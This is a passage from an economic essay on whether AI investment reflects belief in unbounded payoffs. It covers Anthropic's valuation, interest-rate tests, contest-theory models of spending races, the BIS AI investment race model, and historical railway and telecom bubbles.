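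This is probably too demanding, since a company growing that fast wouldn't suddenly slow to 3%. If the steady state starts in 2036 and investors accept a 10% annual return, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires free cash flow of about $272 billion in 2036, or revenue of about $910 billion at a 30% margin. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reached a similar answer before the listing. He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming its revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on his work. His best case for that year was $1.5 trillion of revenue and his worst was $200 billion. If the company's value changed in proportion to revenue, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion today in the best case and $300 billion in the worst. By early December, the share price implied a valuation just below that $2.2 trillion.

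Revenue of $1 trillion would be less than 1% of today's world output. No company has ever sold that much in a year, but justifying the price doesn't require an economic transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, let alone an infinite payoff.

Other analysts are skeptical of such valuations. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that the research firm New Constructs argued that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 and that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. Ludovic Phalippou, who studies private equity, objects that nobody can forecast an AI company's cash flows decades ahead, so the inputs matter much more than the mathematics (Phalippou, 2026, *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*). Damodaran himself expected investors to price Anthropic by comparing it with similar companies rather than to value it (Damodaran, 2026, *The Anthropic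 Prospectus Arrives*).

Phalippou's objection also limits what one can infer from the bankers' method. An investor who believes in AGI can type a higher growth rate into an ordinary spreadsheet. So the backward calculation shows that someone could defend $1.5 trillion without unbounded-payoff reasoning, but it can't show whether buyers used that reasoning.

### Cahn's claim that only AGI explains the spending

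David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that some companies' AI spending showed that they believed in AGI. He wrote that Oracle, Meta and the data center company CoreWeave were "going all in" and that "the only objective that can explain this strategy is AGI." He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly trying to get customers to use AI.

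He reasoned that the investment was far too large for the revenue. ChatGPT was bringing in about $12 billion a year at the time and Anthropic about $5 billion. He also thought that progress in AI was slowing and that leading researchers had become less optimistic about AGI, so the spending implied a rising probability of AGI while the scientific case for it was weakening.

Both premises now look wrong. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion, more than seven times the total he cited. Progress has hardly slowed either. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company that in 2025 expected fast revenue growth would have had a reason to build even without a forecast about AGI.

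Even in 2025 the inference was weaker for some companies than for others. Oracle and CoreWeave build data centers that other companies agree to rent. They need tenants who keep paying, and they have no direct claim on whatever an AGI earns. Belief in AGI still matters indirectly if a tenant can pay only because its own investors hold that belief. Cahn has a better case with Meta, which has no large cloud business and has said publicly that it is pursuing superintelligence. But Zuckerberg also defended the spending as protection against falling behind, and a company can fear that without expecting an unlimited reward.

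### Real interest rates

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) to test whether people expect transformative AI soon. They argued that if people did, these rates would already be high.

A simple version of the standard theory is

r = ρ + γg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings useless. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. Lenders therefore have to offer less and borrowers have to pay more in both cases.

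With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people come to expect growth of 10%, or if growth stays at 2% but people see an 8% chance of extinction every year. The test is attractive because the rate rises whether people expect AI to go extremely well or extremely badly.

Share prices don't have this property. Halperin told Roytburg that shares are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things", including competition between labs and the chance of disaster. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of future profits, so the arrival of AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall. A small example came in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that an OpenAI model had achieved AGI. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2% while CoreWeave's rose 15%. One analyst attributed this to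 OpenAI retaking the lead, since CoreWeave depends heavily on it. If that is right, traders took the news to be about which lab was ahead.

Real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributed some of the rise to AI capital spending. But rates remained far below the roughly 10% he would expect if investors believed in growth of 10% a year. A survey he helped run found that most groups, including AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth.

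Bond investors on average apparently don't expect explosive economic growth soon. This is weak evidence about what people who buy shares in labs expect, because pension funds, insurers and governments hold most bonds, and a few thousand believers can't move a market that large. Betting against bonds is also an awkward way to profit from the belief, because the investor would already be rich or dead by the time the bet paid off.

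The test also misses small probabilities. If everyone in the bond market saw a 5% chance of growth jumping from 2% to 10%, the real rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher, which would be hard to notice among the other influences on it. An investor who reasons from an enormous payoff needs only a small chance of it to invest, so even a market full of such investors might have ordinary interest rates.

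### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, looked at changes in interest rates rather than their level. If a new model makes transformative AI seem closer, long-term bond yields should rise when it comes out. According to Roytburg, they found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin interpreted this to mean that "the market on average has been disappointed".

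By the formula above, yields could also fall because people became less worried about catastrophe. The study can't easily distinguish this from lower hopes, because both reduce r. It also measures surprise, so if investors had expected a spectacular model and got a very good one, yields would fall even though everyone still thought AI would transform the economy. There have also been few major releases, and many other things affect bond prices over several weeks. Andrews and Farboodi used releases from 2023 and 2024, so their result doesn't cover current models.

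Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI companies the same interest rates as other borrowers, after accounting for the size, length and security of the loans and the borrower's age and location. These rates put a rough limit on how risky the lenders thought the companies were. If a lender expects to recover half of a failed loan, charging 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark covers losses only if fewer than about 12% of borrowers fail each year. Lenders evidently didn't regard the typical AI company as a long shot, though loan rates don't show how large a success they thought was possible.

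### The share falls of autumn 2026

The falls in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 test the infinite version of the argument more directly. One disappointing quarter of sales or a rise in interest rates would not change the expected value of an infinite prize.

AI shares fell on October 8 after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion instead of $70 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Most of the difference came from how partners' sales were counted, and the report contained no news about the technology. In early November, Anthropic's updated prospectus showed that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Technology shares then had one of their worst days in years on November 5, as investors worried about opposition to data centers. When Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price later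 that month, Duprey blamed rising bond yields, the gap between its price and its profits, and its two classes of shares.

The good news about AI's abilities did little to help. In the week that the Nasdaq index lost all its gains for 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", prompted by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lichtenberg noted the coincidence. An investor who cared mainly about the chance of AGI should have been buying that week. (Wang also warned that humanity might lose control of such systems, which is hardly a reason to buy.)

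Traders who set prices this way clearly don't believe in an infinite prize. It is harder to tell whether they believe in an enormous finite one, because that would also lose value when interest rates rose. Under PitchBook's assumptions, raising the discount rate from 12% to 13% cuts Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by about 13%. A fixed sum due in 2040 loses about 12% of its present value when the rate rises from 10% to 11%, so a software company and a claim on AGI profits would have fallen by nearly the same amount.

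Poor sales could also matter to an investor who is thinking about AGI. If customers stop increasing their spending, the investor might conclude that AI is less useful than it seemed, or that the lab will run out of money before it reaches AGI. Either conclusion would lower the investor's estimate of the odds of winning a finite prize.

A believer in unbounded payoffs could reply that other people set the price. Some investors may hold Anthropic's shares whatever happens, while the daily price depends on others who trade on revenue and bond yields. Investors did disagree, and CBS News quoted a comment about their "wildly different opinions" of how profitable Anthropic would be. Only about 5% of its shares were in the public offering, so fairly few buyers and sellers could move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. That may be why the price rose 44% from its low to the close on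 November 30.

The reply is right that a falling price can't prove that nobody reasons this way. But by the reply's own account, such investors have limited money. All the shares in the offering would have cost about $72 billion at the low of $73.85. If investors willing to pay any price had had that much available, they would have bought the shares long before the price fell that far. Even someone who thinks a share is infinitely valuable can spend only what they have or can borrow, and that money buys fewer shares when the price is high.

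Private rounds show more about who funds the labs than Nasdaq trading does, since most of that trading moves money between shareholders rather than to the company. Optimists also have more influence in private rounds, because a lab can choose its backers and doubters can't easily bet against it. Yet private investors reacted to revenue as well. OpenAI's sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at about $50 billion a year through November, about 20% below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, linked the stall to the company's latest model. OpenAI had trouble completing a $20 billion round even after asking for less, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. A few rich investors who ignored revenue could have filled that round by themselves.

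## How the size of a prize drives spending in a contest

Investors who watch revenue and interest rates can still fund more spending than is good for them as a group. This can happen when labs are in a contest, where every entrant pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize. Economists first built models of contests to explain activities such as lobbying and patent races. The models show how belief in a larger prize raises spending, and when it doesn't.

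### When spending buys a better chance

In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a lab that spends x while its rivals together spend y has an expected profit of

V × x / (x + y) − x

The lab should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × y / (x + y)² = 1. If N equal rivals all do this, then y is (N − 1) times x, each lab spends V(N − 1)/N², and their total spending is

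V × (N − 1) / N

With a prize of 100, two rival labs spend 25 each, or 50 together, and each has an expected profit of 25. Neither can increase its expected profit by changing only its own spending. A lab that raised its spending to 36 would have a 59% chance of winning, but its expected profit would fall to 23. Cutting its spending to 16 would also reduce its expected profit to 23. Five rival labs spend 16 each, or 80 together, and each has an expected profit of 4.

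Spending in this model is proportional to the prize. If everyone comes to believe the prize is ten times larger, everyone spends ten times as much. Total spending also rises with the number of rivals, so diversified funding may increase it.

### When the highest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and the others lose what they spent. It is an extreme case of a Tullock contest, in which extra spending can affect the odds of winning more or less strongly.

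No fixed budget is safe in such a contest. If one lab spends 60, its rival can win by spending 61. The first lab could then spend 62, and so on, until winning is barely worth the cost and one of them would rather spend nothing. The other could then have won by spending almost nothing, so each lab has to be unpredictable. With two equal labs and a prize of 100, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends x then wins with probability x/100, so its average winnings are x, the same as its spending.

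Each lab spends 50 on average, so expected total spending is 100, the whole prize. In half of all cases, the two labs together spend more than the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proves that expected total spending equals the prize however many equal rivals there are.

A large prize doesn't by itself make an investment good, because equally strong rivals who see the same prize will spend more as it grows. In an all-pay auction between them, the expected profit is zero whether the prize is $1 trillion or $1 quadrillion. The five labs in the Tullock contest expect some profit, but together they still spend 80% of the prize.

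Labs don't set their budgets at random, but their rivals do have to guess at them. AI development probably lies between the two models, because more computing power helps a lab but doesn't guarantee a lead. For example, DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model in early 2025.

### One believer is not enough

Suppose one lab's backers think that winning is worth 200 and the other's think it is worth 100. One might expect total spending to rise, but in an all-pay auction it falls. If v1 is the higher value and v2 the lower, the strategies that Baye and colleagues describe give an expected total of

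(v2 / 2) × (1 + v2 / v1)

The two labs' total spending averages 100 when both value the prize at 100, but 75 when the believer values it at 200. The sceptic will never spend more than 100, so the believer has no reason to spend more than that and still spends 50 on average. But the believer could now win for certain by spending slightly over 100 and still make a large profit. The sceptic therefore stays out half the time, and its average spending falls from 50 to 25. Adding more sceptics who value the prize at 100 doesn't raise the total above 75.

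The result is less surprising in the Tullock contest, where expected total spending is v1 × v2 / (v1 + v2). One believer raises that total, but never above v2.

| Value of the prize to each lab | Total spending, Tullock contest | Expected total, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 and 100 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 and 100 | 91 | 55 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

In both models, a single lab whose backers believe in an enormous prize has a limited effect on total spending. Spending rises sharply when a second well-funded lab shares the belief. If both labs treat the prize as infinite, neither has a reason to stop, so each spends everything it can raise.

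The calculation assumes that each lab knows how much the other values the prize. A believer who wrongly thinks a rival is also a believer will spend much more than the table shows. Public predictions of superintelligence may therefore raise spending even if the people making them are exaggerating, as long as rivals believe them.

A lab that is better at the work can also act like a believer. Baye and colleagues note that a contestant who finds effort easier behaves like one who values the prize more. So a lab with cheap chips and excellent researchers could discourage weaker rivals even if it doesn't expect AGI to be worth more than they do.

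Fear of losing an existing business has a similar effect, because a company's incentive to spend depends on the difference between winning and losing. A company that would gain 100 by winning and lose 50 of its existing business by losing should act as if the prize were 150. Two such companies in an all-pay auction would spend a combined 150 on average, although there is only 100 to win. Each would end up 50 worse off on average, but staying out wouldn't help, since a company that did so would still lose the 50.

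### Budgets, and what happens when investors lift them

A lab's funding limits how much it can spend. Suppose two labs are in a Tullock contest for a prize of 1,000, and neither can raise more than 10. Without that limit, each would spend 250, but with it each spends 10, for a total of 20. They would still spend 20 if the prize were ten times larger. Belief in a bigger prize raises their spending only if it also persuades someone to supply more money.

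If only one lab can raise as much as it likes, it spends 90 and the other spends 10, which gives the richer lab a 90% chance of winning. If both can, each spends 250, and the total rises from 100 to 500. So when investors remove the poorer lab's limit, that lab spends 240 more and its rival spends 160 more. By the same logic, Alphabet might have spent less on Google DeepMind if investors hadn't given OpenAI and Anthropic so much money.

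A budget limit can increase total spending. Suppose that in the all-pay auction where one lab (the believer) values the prize at 200 and the other (the sceptic) values it at 100, neither can spend more than 45. The believer can no longer outspend the sceptic, so the sceptic has no reason to hold back. Both spend the full 45, and each has an even chance of winning. Total spending is 90, compared with 75 without the limit.

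The limits on AI companies' spending have been loosening as they borrow more. By July 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt in five years, adding about $350 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. A company that believes in a huge prize can spend more by borrowing, even from lenders who expect only repayment.

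More money should also speed up progress. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (July 2026), by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, applies contest theory to current AI spending. It models firms that compete over time for a few dominant positions. A firm that invests more improves its prospects partly by taking business from its rivals. The firm counts that business as a gain, but the sector as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. Firms therefore invest more than the technology's returns to society justify.

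Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, investment was about 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of the money was excess. When demand was less elastic, meaning customers bought little more when prices fell, investment was around three times the efficient level, and two thirds was excess.

A model much simpler than the BIS's helps explain why demand matters. Suppose that the sector's revenue is 20 times the square root of its total investment, and that firms share the revenue in proportion to what they invest. The firms' combined surplus is largest, at 100, when they invest 100 in total and earn revenue of 200. Five competing firms would invest 324 in total, more than three times as much, and earn revenue of 360, leaving a surplus of only 36.

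Firms would overinvest less if extra capacity brought in more new business. If revenue grew as the 0.8 power of investment instead of the square root (the 0.5 power), five rivals would invest about 2.5 times the best amount for the group instead of 3.2 times. When lower prices barely raise demand, much of what a firm gains by expanding comes from its rivals.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* applies Rungcharoenkitkul's model to total AI investment of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. It measures the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. Competitive pressure raises spending and reduces this surplus, which could become negative in a scenario where AI's productivity is half of what firms expected and they lose part of their financing.

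The simple model gives a similar result. If revenue is half of what the five rivals expected, they get back 180 of the 324 they invested and lose 144. Firms that had invested a total of only 100 would break even.

Rivalry also increases the losses from overestimating revenue. Suppose firms expect twice as much revenue as they will actually get. A firm with no rivals would invest 400, get back 400 instead of the 800 it expected, and break even. Five rivals with the same mistaken belief would together invest 1,296, get back 720 and lose 576, which could bankrupt them.

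Debt makes a disappointment worse in Rungcharoenkitkul's model because AI hardware is specialised. A firm that can't repay its lenders has to sell equipment, and the most likely buyers are other AI firms, which are probably short of money too. Equipment prices then fall, and the losses grow with the amount firms have borrowed. Because firms also own stakes in one another, one failure can spread, especially if a few firms are at the centre of the network.

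Firms can gain a head start by committing money before they know how productive the technology will be. If they all do this, the advantage largely cancels out, but they have all given up the chance to adjust when better information arrives. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely, and that only a strong improvement in AI's productivity can sustain the boom. The BIS suggests that shortages may add to the problem, because firms sign long contracts to secure chips and electricity.

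Firms in these models can estimate a finite prize correctly and still overspend, so the BIS result is evidence that overspending can be explained without unbounded-payoff reasoning.

However, the result depends on AI being a contest. Rungcharoenkitkul calls potential demand for AI "clearly vast", enough to justify a lot of new computing power, and worries about overspending only to the extent that contest motives shape firms' decisions. Company accounts can't show how much less a firm would have invested without rivals. The estimate also doubles when one assumption about demand changes, so 1.5 is better read as a sign that the excess could be large than as a measurement.

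### What "efficient" leaves out

Spending that is too high for the firms can still be too low for everyone else, because customers can gain more from a product than the price they pay. A surplus based on revenue leaves out that extra gain, which could be most of the value, as Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the gains from innovation suggests.

Suppose customers in the simple model get two dollars of benefit for every dollar they pay. The total investment that is best for firms and customers together is then 400. The five rivals' total of 324 is below that, even though it is more than three times the best amount for the firms alone.

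Research also helps people who neither paid for it nor bought anything. Sheremeta (2013), in a survey of contest experiments, notes that this benefit to others may make the extra research spending in a patent race desirable for society. A losing lab's published methods remain useful, and its researchers can take what they learned to another company.

But revenue also leaves out harm. If every dollar of investment did a dollar of damage to outsiders in the simple model, for instance through higher electricity prices, the best total would fall from 100 to 25, before counting any benefit to customers. A serious chance of catastrophe would matter much more than electricity bills. The BIS estimate is therefore better evidence about whether investors and lenders will get their money back than about whether society is building too much AI.

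### How people behave in contest experiments

People in laboratory contests often spend even more than the theory predicts. In a 2006 study, Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky had groups of four, eight and 12 people bid repeatedly in all-pay auctions for a prize of known value. Everyone in a group valued the prize equally, so their bids should have added up to the prize's value on average. But they added up to roughly two to three times as much, and the groups kept overbidding after several rounds of practice.

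Sheremeta's survey also found significant overbidding in all-pay auctions, though it is less common with only two bidders. In tournaments, where effort and luck together determine who ranks first, average effort is close to the prediction.

Some people may enjoy winning. If so, the prize is worth more to them than the experimenter assumes. The same could be true of a founder who would supposedly rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Others may misjudge their chances or get caught up in beating the people around them.

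A later review by Sheremeta found that the theory predicts whether spending will rise or fall better than it predicts how much people spend. People generally spend more when the prize is larger, and weaker contestants tend to give up against stronger ones. This supports the claim that one extreme believer can discourage rivals, though the size of that effect in AI is unknown.

Laboratory subjects usually play for small sums, and nobody checks their decisions. An AI company has a finance department, a board and lenders who might stop it from overbidding. But the subjects know exactly what the prize is worth, while AI companies have to guess. Companies that overestimate the prize will tend to spend more, so those with the largest budgets may be the ones that overestimated it most.

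### Several winners and assets that last

Contest models exaggerate the pressure to spend if the market has room for everyone. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* describes a standard result for contests with several identical prizes. With three prizes that contestants value differently, the three contestants who value them most can expect a profit, whereas only the top contestant can if there is one prize.

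Dividing the prize does not by itself reduce spending. If five equal labs compete for two prizes of 50 in an all-pay auction, expected total spending is still 100, because if there were any profit to be made, labs at risk of winning nothing would spend more. Spending falls sharply only when there are as many places as serious contenders. Amodei expects three or four AI companies to survive. If there are only about that many serious contenders, most of today's spending may not be contest spending.

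The pressure to spend also falls if labs keep some customers whatever their rivals spend. Suppose the total prize is 100, but two labs each have loyal customers worth 30, so only the remaining 40 is open to competition. In a Tullock contest, they would spend a total of 20, instead of the 50 they would spend if the whole prize were open.

A growing market can have the same effect. If a new data center serves customers who would otherwise have had no computing power, it takes little business from anyone else. Casado's observation that there are "no dark GPUs" suggests that much of the expansion so far has served such customers. That could change quickly if the data centers now under construction open just as demand slows.

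The models also assume that a loser's money is gone, but a company that loses the race may still own useful buildings and chips. If labs can recover half of what they spend whether they win or lose, each dollar of spending costs them 50 cents. Two labs in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100 would then spend 100 in total instead of 50, but they would get 50 back, so durable assets increase total spending without increasing the amount wasted.

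Chips may not last long enough to be worth much to the loser of a contest. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, reports that technical estimates of their useful life have converged on one to three years. Heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and newer chips make old ones uneconomic. Nvidia's GB200, for example, ran models four to five times as fast as its H100. However, part of the evidence is the opinion of one unnamed Google engineer, and old chips presumably stay worth running for longer when computing power is scarce.

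In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that short-lived chips also make it harder for others to benefit from overbuilding. When the telecoms boom ended in 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply, but by the time an AI company fails, its chips may be nearly worthless. The buildings and power connections will last much longer, though a lab with no other business would have to find a buyer for them.

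## Railways, telecoms and other technology bubbles

Firms competing for a prize can overspend even when they estimate its value correctly. In real booms, investors have often misjudged that value too. Two of the most expensive cases were British railways in the 1840s and telecoms in the late 1990s.

Economists speak of a bubble when an asset's price rises above its fundamental value, the present value of the profits its owners can expect. In everyday use, a bubble is any steep rise in prices followed by a crash. But a crash doesn't prove that the earlier price was unreasonable. The online toy shop eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, was valued at $7.7 billion in February 2000 and closed 13 months later. A buyer could have defended that price by giving the company a 5% chance of becoming worth $154 billion. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out in *Bubbles and Crashes* that people can come up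 with a justification for any price.

Someone who calls a boom a bubble may mean that prices were too high given what investors knew, that companies built too much, or that investors lost money even though the technology succeeded. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, investors can lose their money on railway shares that were reasonably priced when they bought them, and the railway may still be worth having.

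### British railways in the 1840s

In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which brought in roughly £6 million a year, or just over 1% of national output. Parliament authorised another 2,700 miles that year and 4,538 the next. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, about 7.3% of national output and more than twice the military budget, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

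Odlyzko calculated that investors must have been expecting railway revenue to reach about £60 million a year by around 1850, because the planned lines needed that much to be profitable. That was ten times the 1845 level, over 10% of national output and about as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Odlyzko compares the investors to people who build a 50,000-seat ballpark and count on a crowd of at least 150,000.

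Hardly anyone did this sum at the time. Specialists called traffic takers forecast each line's revenue from existing traffic on roads and canals. Their method had worked very well in the 1830s, but it didn't account for competition between railways. By 1845 rival lines were multiplying, so forecasts that each looked sensible could add up to an impossible total.

Promoters also underestimated costs. According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), they typically promised that a new line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines actually cost 50% to 100% more and seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500. At the midpoints of those ranges, yearly revenue was less than 4% of the construction cost, even before the expense of running trains, while safe government bonds yielded about 3%. There was also fraud, most famously by George Hudson, the "Railway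 King", but Odlyzko thinks it mainly hid the poor returns for a while.

British railway shares fell by about two thirds between August 1845 and April 1850, from 1,984 to 673 on the daily index in Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012). Charlotte Brontë owned shares with an original price of £50 that rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

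Brontë was not a typical investor, though. Campbell and Turner studied two of Parliament's printed lists of people who had promised money to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stock examples of naive investors, supplied only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied about 31%. Small investors probably mattered more than these figures suggest, because the list from the peak of the mania leaves out anyone who promised less than £2,000, and neither list shows who later bought shares on the market. But most of the original money came from people with experience of business or investing.

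These investors could make large bets with little cash. A buyer usually paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest as construction went on. If a buyer had paid £5 on a £50 share, a 10% rise in the value of the full share doubled the buyer's money. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this leverage amplified the boom, and that share prices came under downward pressure when companies called for the remaining payments.

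Researchers still disagree about whether prices were too high given what people knew. Odlyzko thinks newspapers and simple arithmetic were enough to show that a crash was coming, although nobody yet had proper statistics on national output. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors predicted the next changes in dividends well and priced shares accordingly, but couldn't predict further ahead.

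The railways themselves stayed in use. Companies had built more than customers needed in 1850, but demand had caught up by 1900. The network tripled to 7,336 miles by 1852. It peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range enthusiasts had hoped for by 1851. By 1905 railway revenue was 6% of national output.

### A mania that paid off

An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, eventually turned out well for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts the initial commitments at more than 8% of a year's national output and the final cost at about twice that. Share prices jumped in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed. In January 1840, a group of major railways, excluding three of the best lines, had a market value of £14.9 million, compared with the £18.0 million shareholders had invested in them.

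Investors kept paying, partly because they had already sunk so much into the lines, and trade eventually picked up. Across 52 established railways, dividends rose from 4.3% of the money invested in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847. Someone who had bought one original share in the London and South Western Railway and paid every later call had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. The dividends were well below the 10% to 15% that promoters had promised, but the returns were good enough to convince people that the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong. The memory of this success helped cause the much worse mania of the 1840s.

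In January 1840, the first mania would have looked like a failure. Histories of bubbles also tend to leave out the successes. Odlyzko quotes Charles Kindleberger's statement in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard work, that the book covers only booms that ended in financial crises. Readers of such books will naturally conclude that booms always end badly, because the books include only those that did.

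However, one success doesn't make the odds good. Britain's third railway mania, in the 1860s, added about as much track as the one in the 1840s (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*), but it was another disaster for investors.

### Telecoms and the hundred-day claim

Telecom investors in the late 1990s relied on a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which appeared in a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced one version of the claim to UUNET, a company that carried internet traffic, and explained in a follow-up that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Commerce officials repeated the figure repeatedly in speeches, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), and companies kept laying cable.

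Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* showed that traffic was doubling about once a year. That is fast, but the claimed rate of doubling every 100 days would mean growing more than twelvefold in a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the true one. A company that built for the claimed rate would end up with about 250 times the capacity it needed, and traffic would take another eight years of doubling to fill it. Nobody overbuilt by that much, but the calculation shows how investors can end up with a glut even in a market that grows very quickly.

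Building long-haul fiber networks in the US cost about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP. European phone companies spent a similar amount on 3G mobile licences, which gave them only the right to use the airwaves. Total US investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% at its peak, according to Ahamed (2026).

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion of market value. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that, after inflation, the index didn't recover until 2018. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, and the fiber company Global Crossing both went bankrupt. Their shareholders lost nearly everything and their lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing had listed assets of more than $22 billion when it failed. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million.

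The fiber was still in the ground, and its new owners had paid so little for it that they could sell capacity cheaply. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, dates full use of the fiber to 2010. That claim is imprecise, but it roughly fits the eight years in the calculation above.

### Three theories of booms and busts

Share prices can rise and then fall without anyone being foolish. In Durand's formula, a share with a $1 dividend and a discount rate of 8% is worth $25 if dividends will grow at 4%. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth $16.67 or $50, an average of about $33. If investors then learn that growth will be 4%, the price falls by a quarter, even though their average forecast was already 4%. Pástor and Veronesi used similar reasoning in 2006 to explain the Nasdaq's high prices.

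Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, proposed a second mechanism. At first, a new technology is so small that investors can diversify away most of its risk. Good results push its share prices up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then a disappointment would hurt everyone at once. Investors demand a higher return for a risk they can't diversify away, which lowers prices. For example, a share with a $1 dividend growing at 3% is worth $20 at a discount rate of 8%. If good news raises the dividend to $1.20 but also raises the discount rate to 10%, the share drops to about $17.

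This theory predicts that technology shares will fall while the technology's prospects are still improving, and fall further than other shares. Tests of the theory found some support in the dot-com crash and in the fall of US railroad shares up to 1857. Investors in the model never expect a crash, but one appears in hindsight because historians study only the technologies that went on to transform the economy.

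The evidence mostly goes against this model. Campbell and Turner's *The Greatest Bubble in History* (2010) tested the idea on Britain's railway mania and found little support. Gutierrez and Ready's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (2026) found that under the original settings the model produces a crash only if the economy-wide decision on whether to adopt the technology comes on a preset date. If firms can adopt whenever it suits them, the risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising. The paper also found that dot-com companies' profitability fell along with their share prices, whereas the model predicts that it should have been improving. AI companies' profitability and share prices rose together through 2025. The falls of autumn 2026 followed bad news about sales and financing, so they don't fit the predicted pattern well either.

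The economist Carlota Perez sees a crash as a normal stage in a technological revolution that lasts 50 to 60 years. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) describes an installation period in which speculators pay for new infrastructure and bubbles form. A financial crash then leads governments to regulate and pushes capital toward practical uses. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads and the economy grows more steadily.

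If AI is a new revolution, the sequence predicts a crash followed by decades of useful growth. But AI could also be a late stage of the computing revolution, whose crash came in 2000. The theory gives investors little help in choosing between these interpretations and no help in predicting dates.

Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a bubble followed, to avoid studying only famous crashes. They concluded that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will make money from an invention, when investors can buy shares in companies focused almost entirely on it, when a persuasive story gives people the same expectations, and when many inexperienced investors are buying.

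Their definition weakens the result a little, because they call a boom and bust a bubble only if it involved both a story and an influx of novices. Britain's railway mania also fits their account poorly, because so much of the money came from merchants. AI plainly has the uncertainty and the story, and Anthropic's listing let the public buy shares in a company that does little except AI. Inexperienced investors are harder to find in large numbers. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals, but that is a small part of its funding.

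### How AI compares

AI spending is large by historical standards. The biggest cloud companies' capital spending is around 2% of US output a year. That is similar to the rise in technology investment during the 1990s, but less than a third of the share of output that Britain spent on railways in 1847, during the railway mania.

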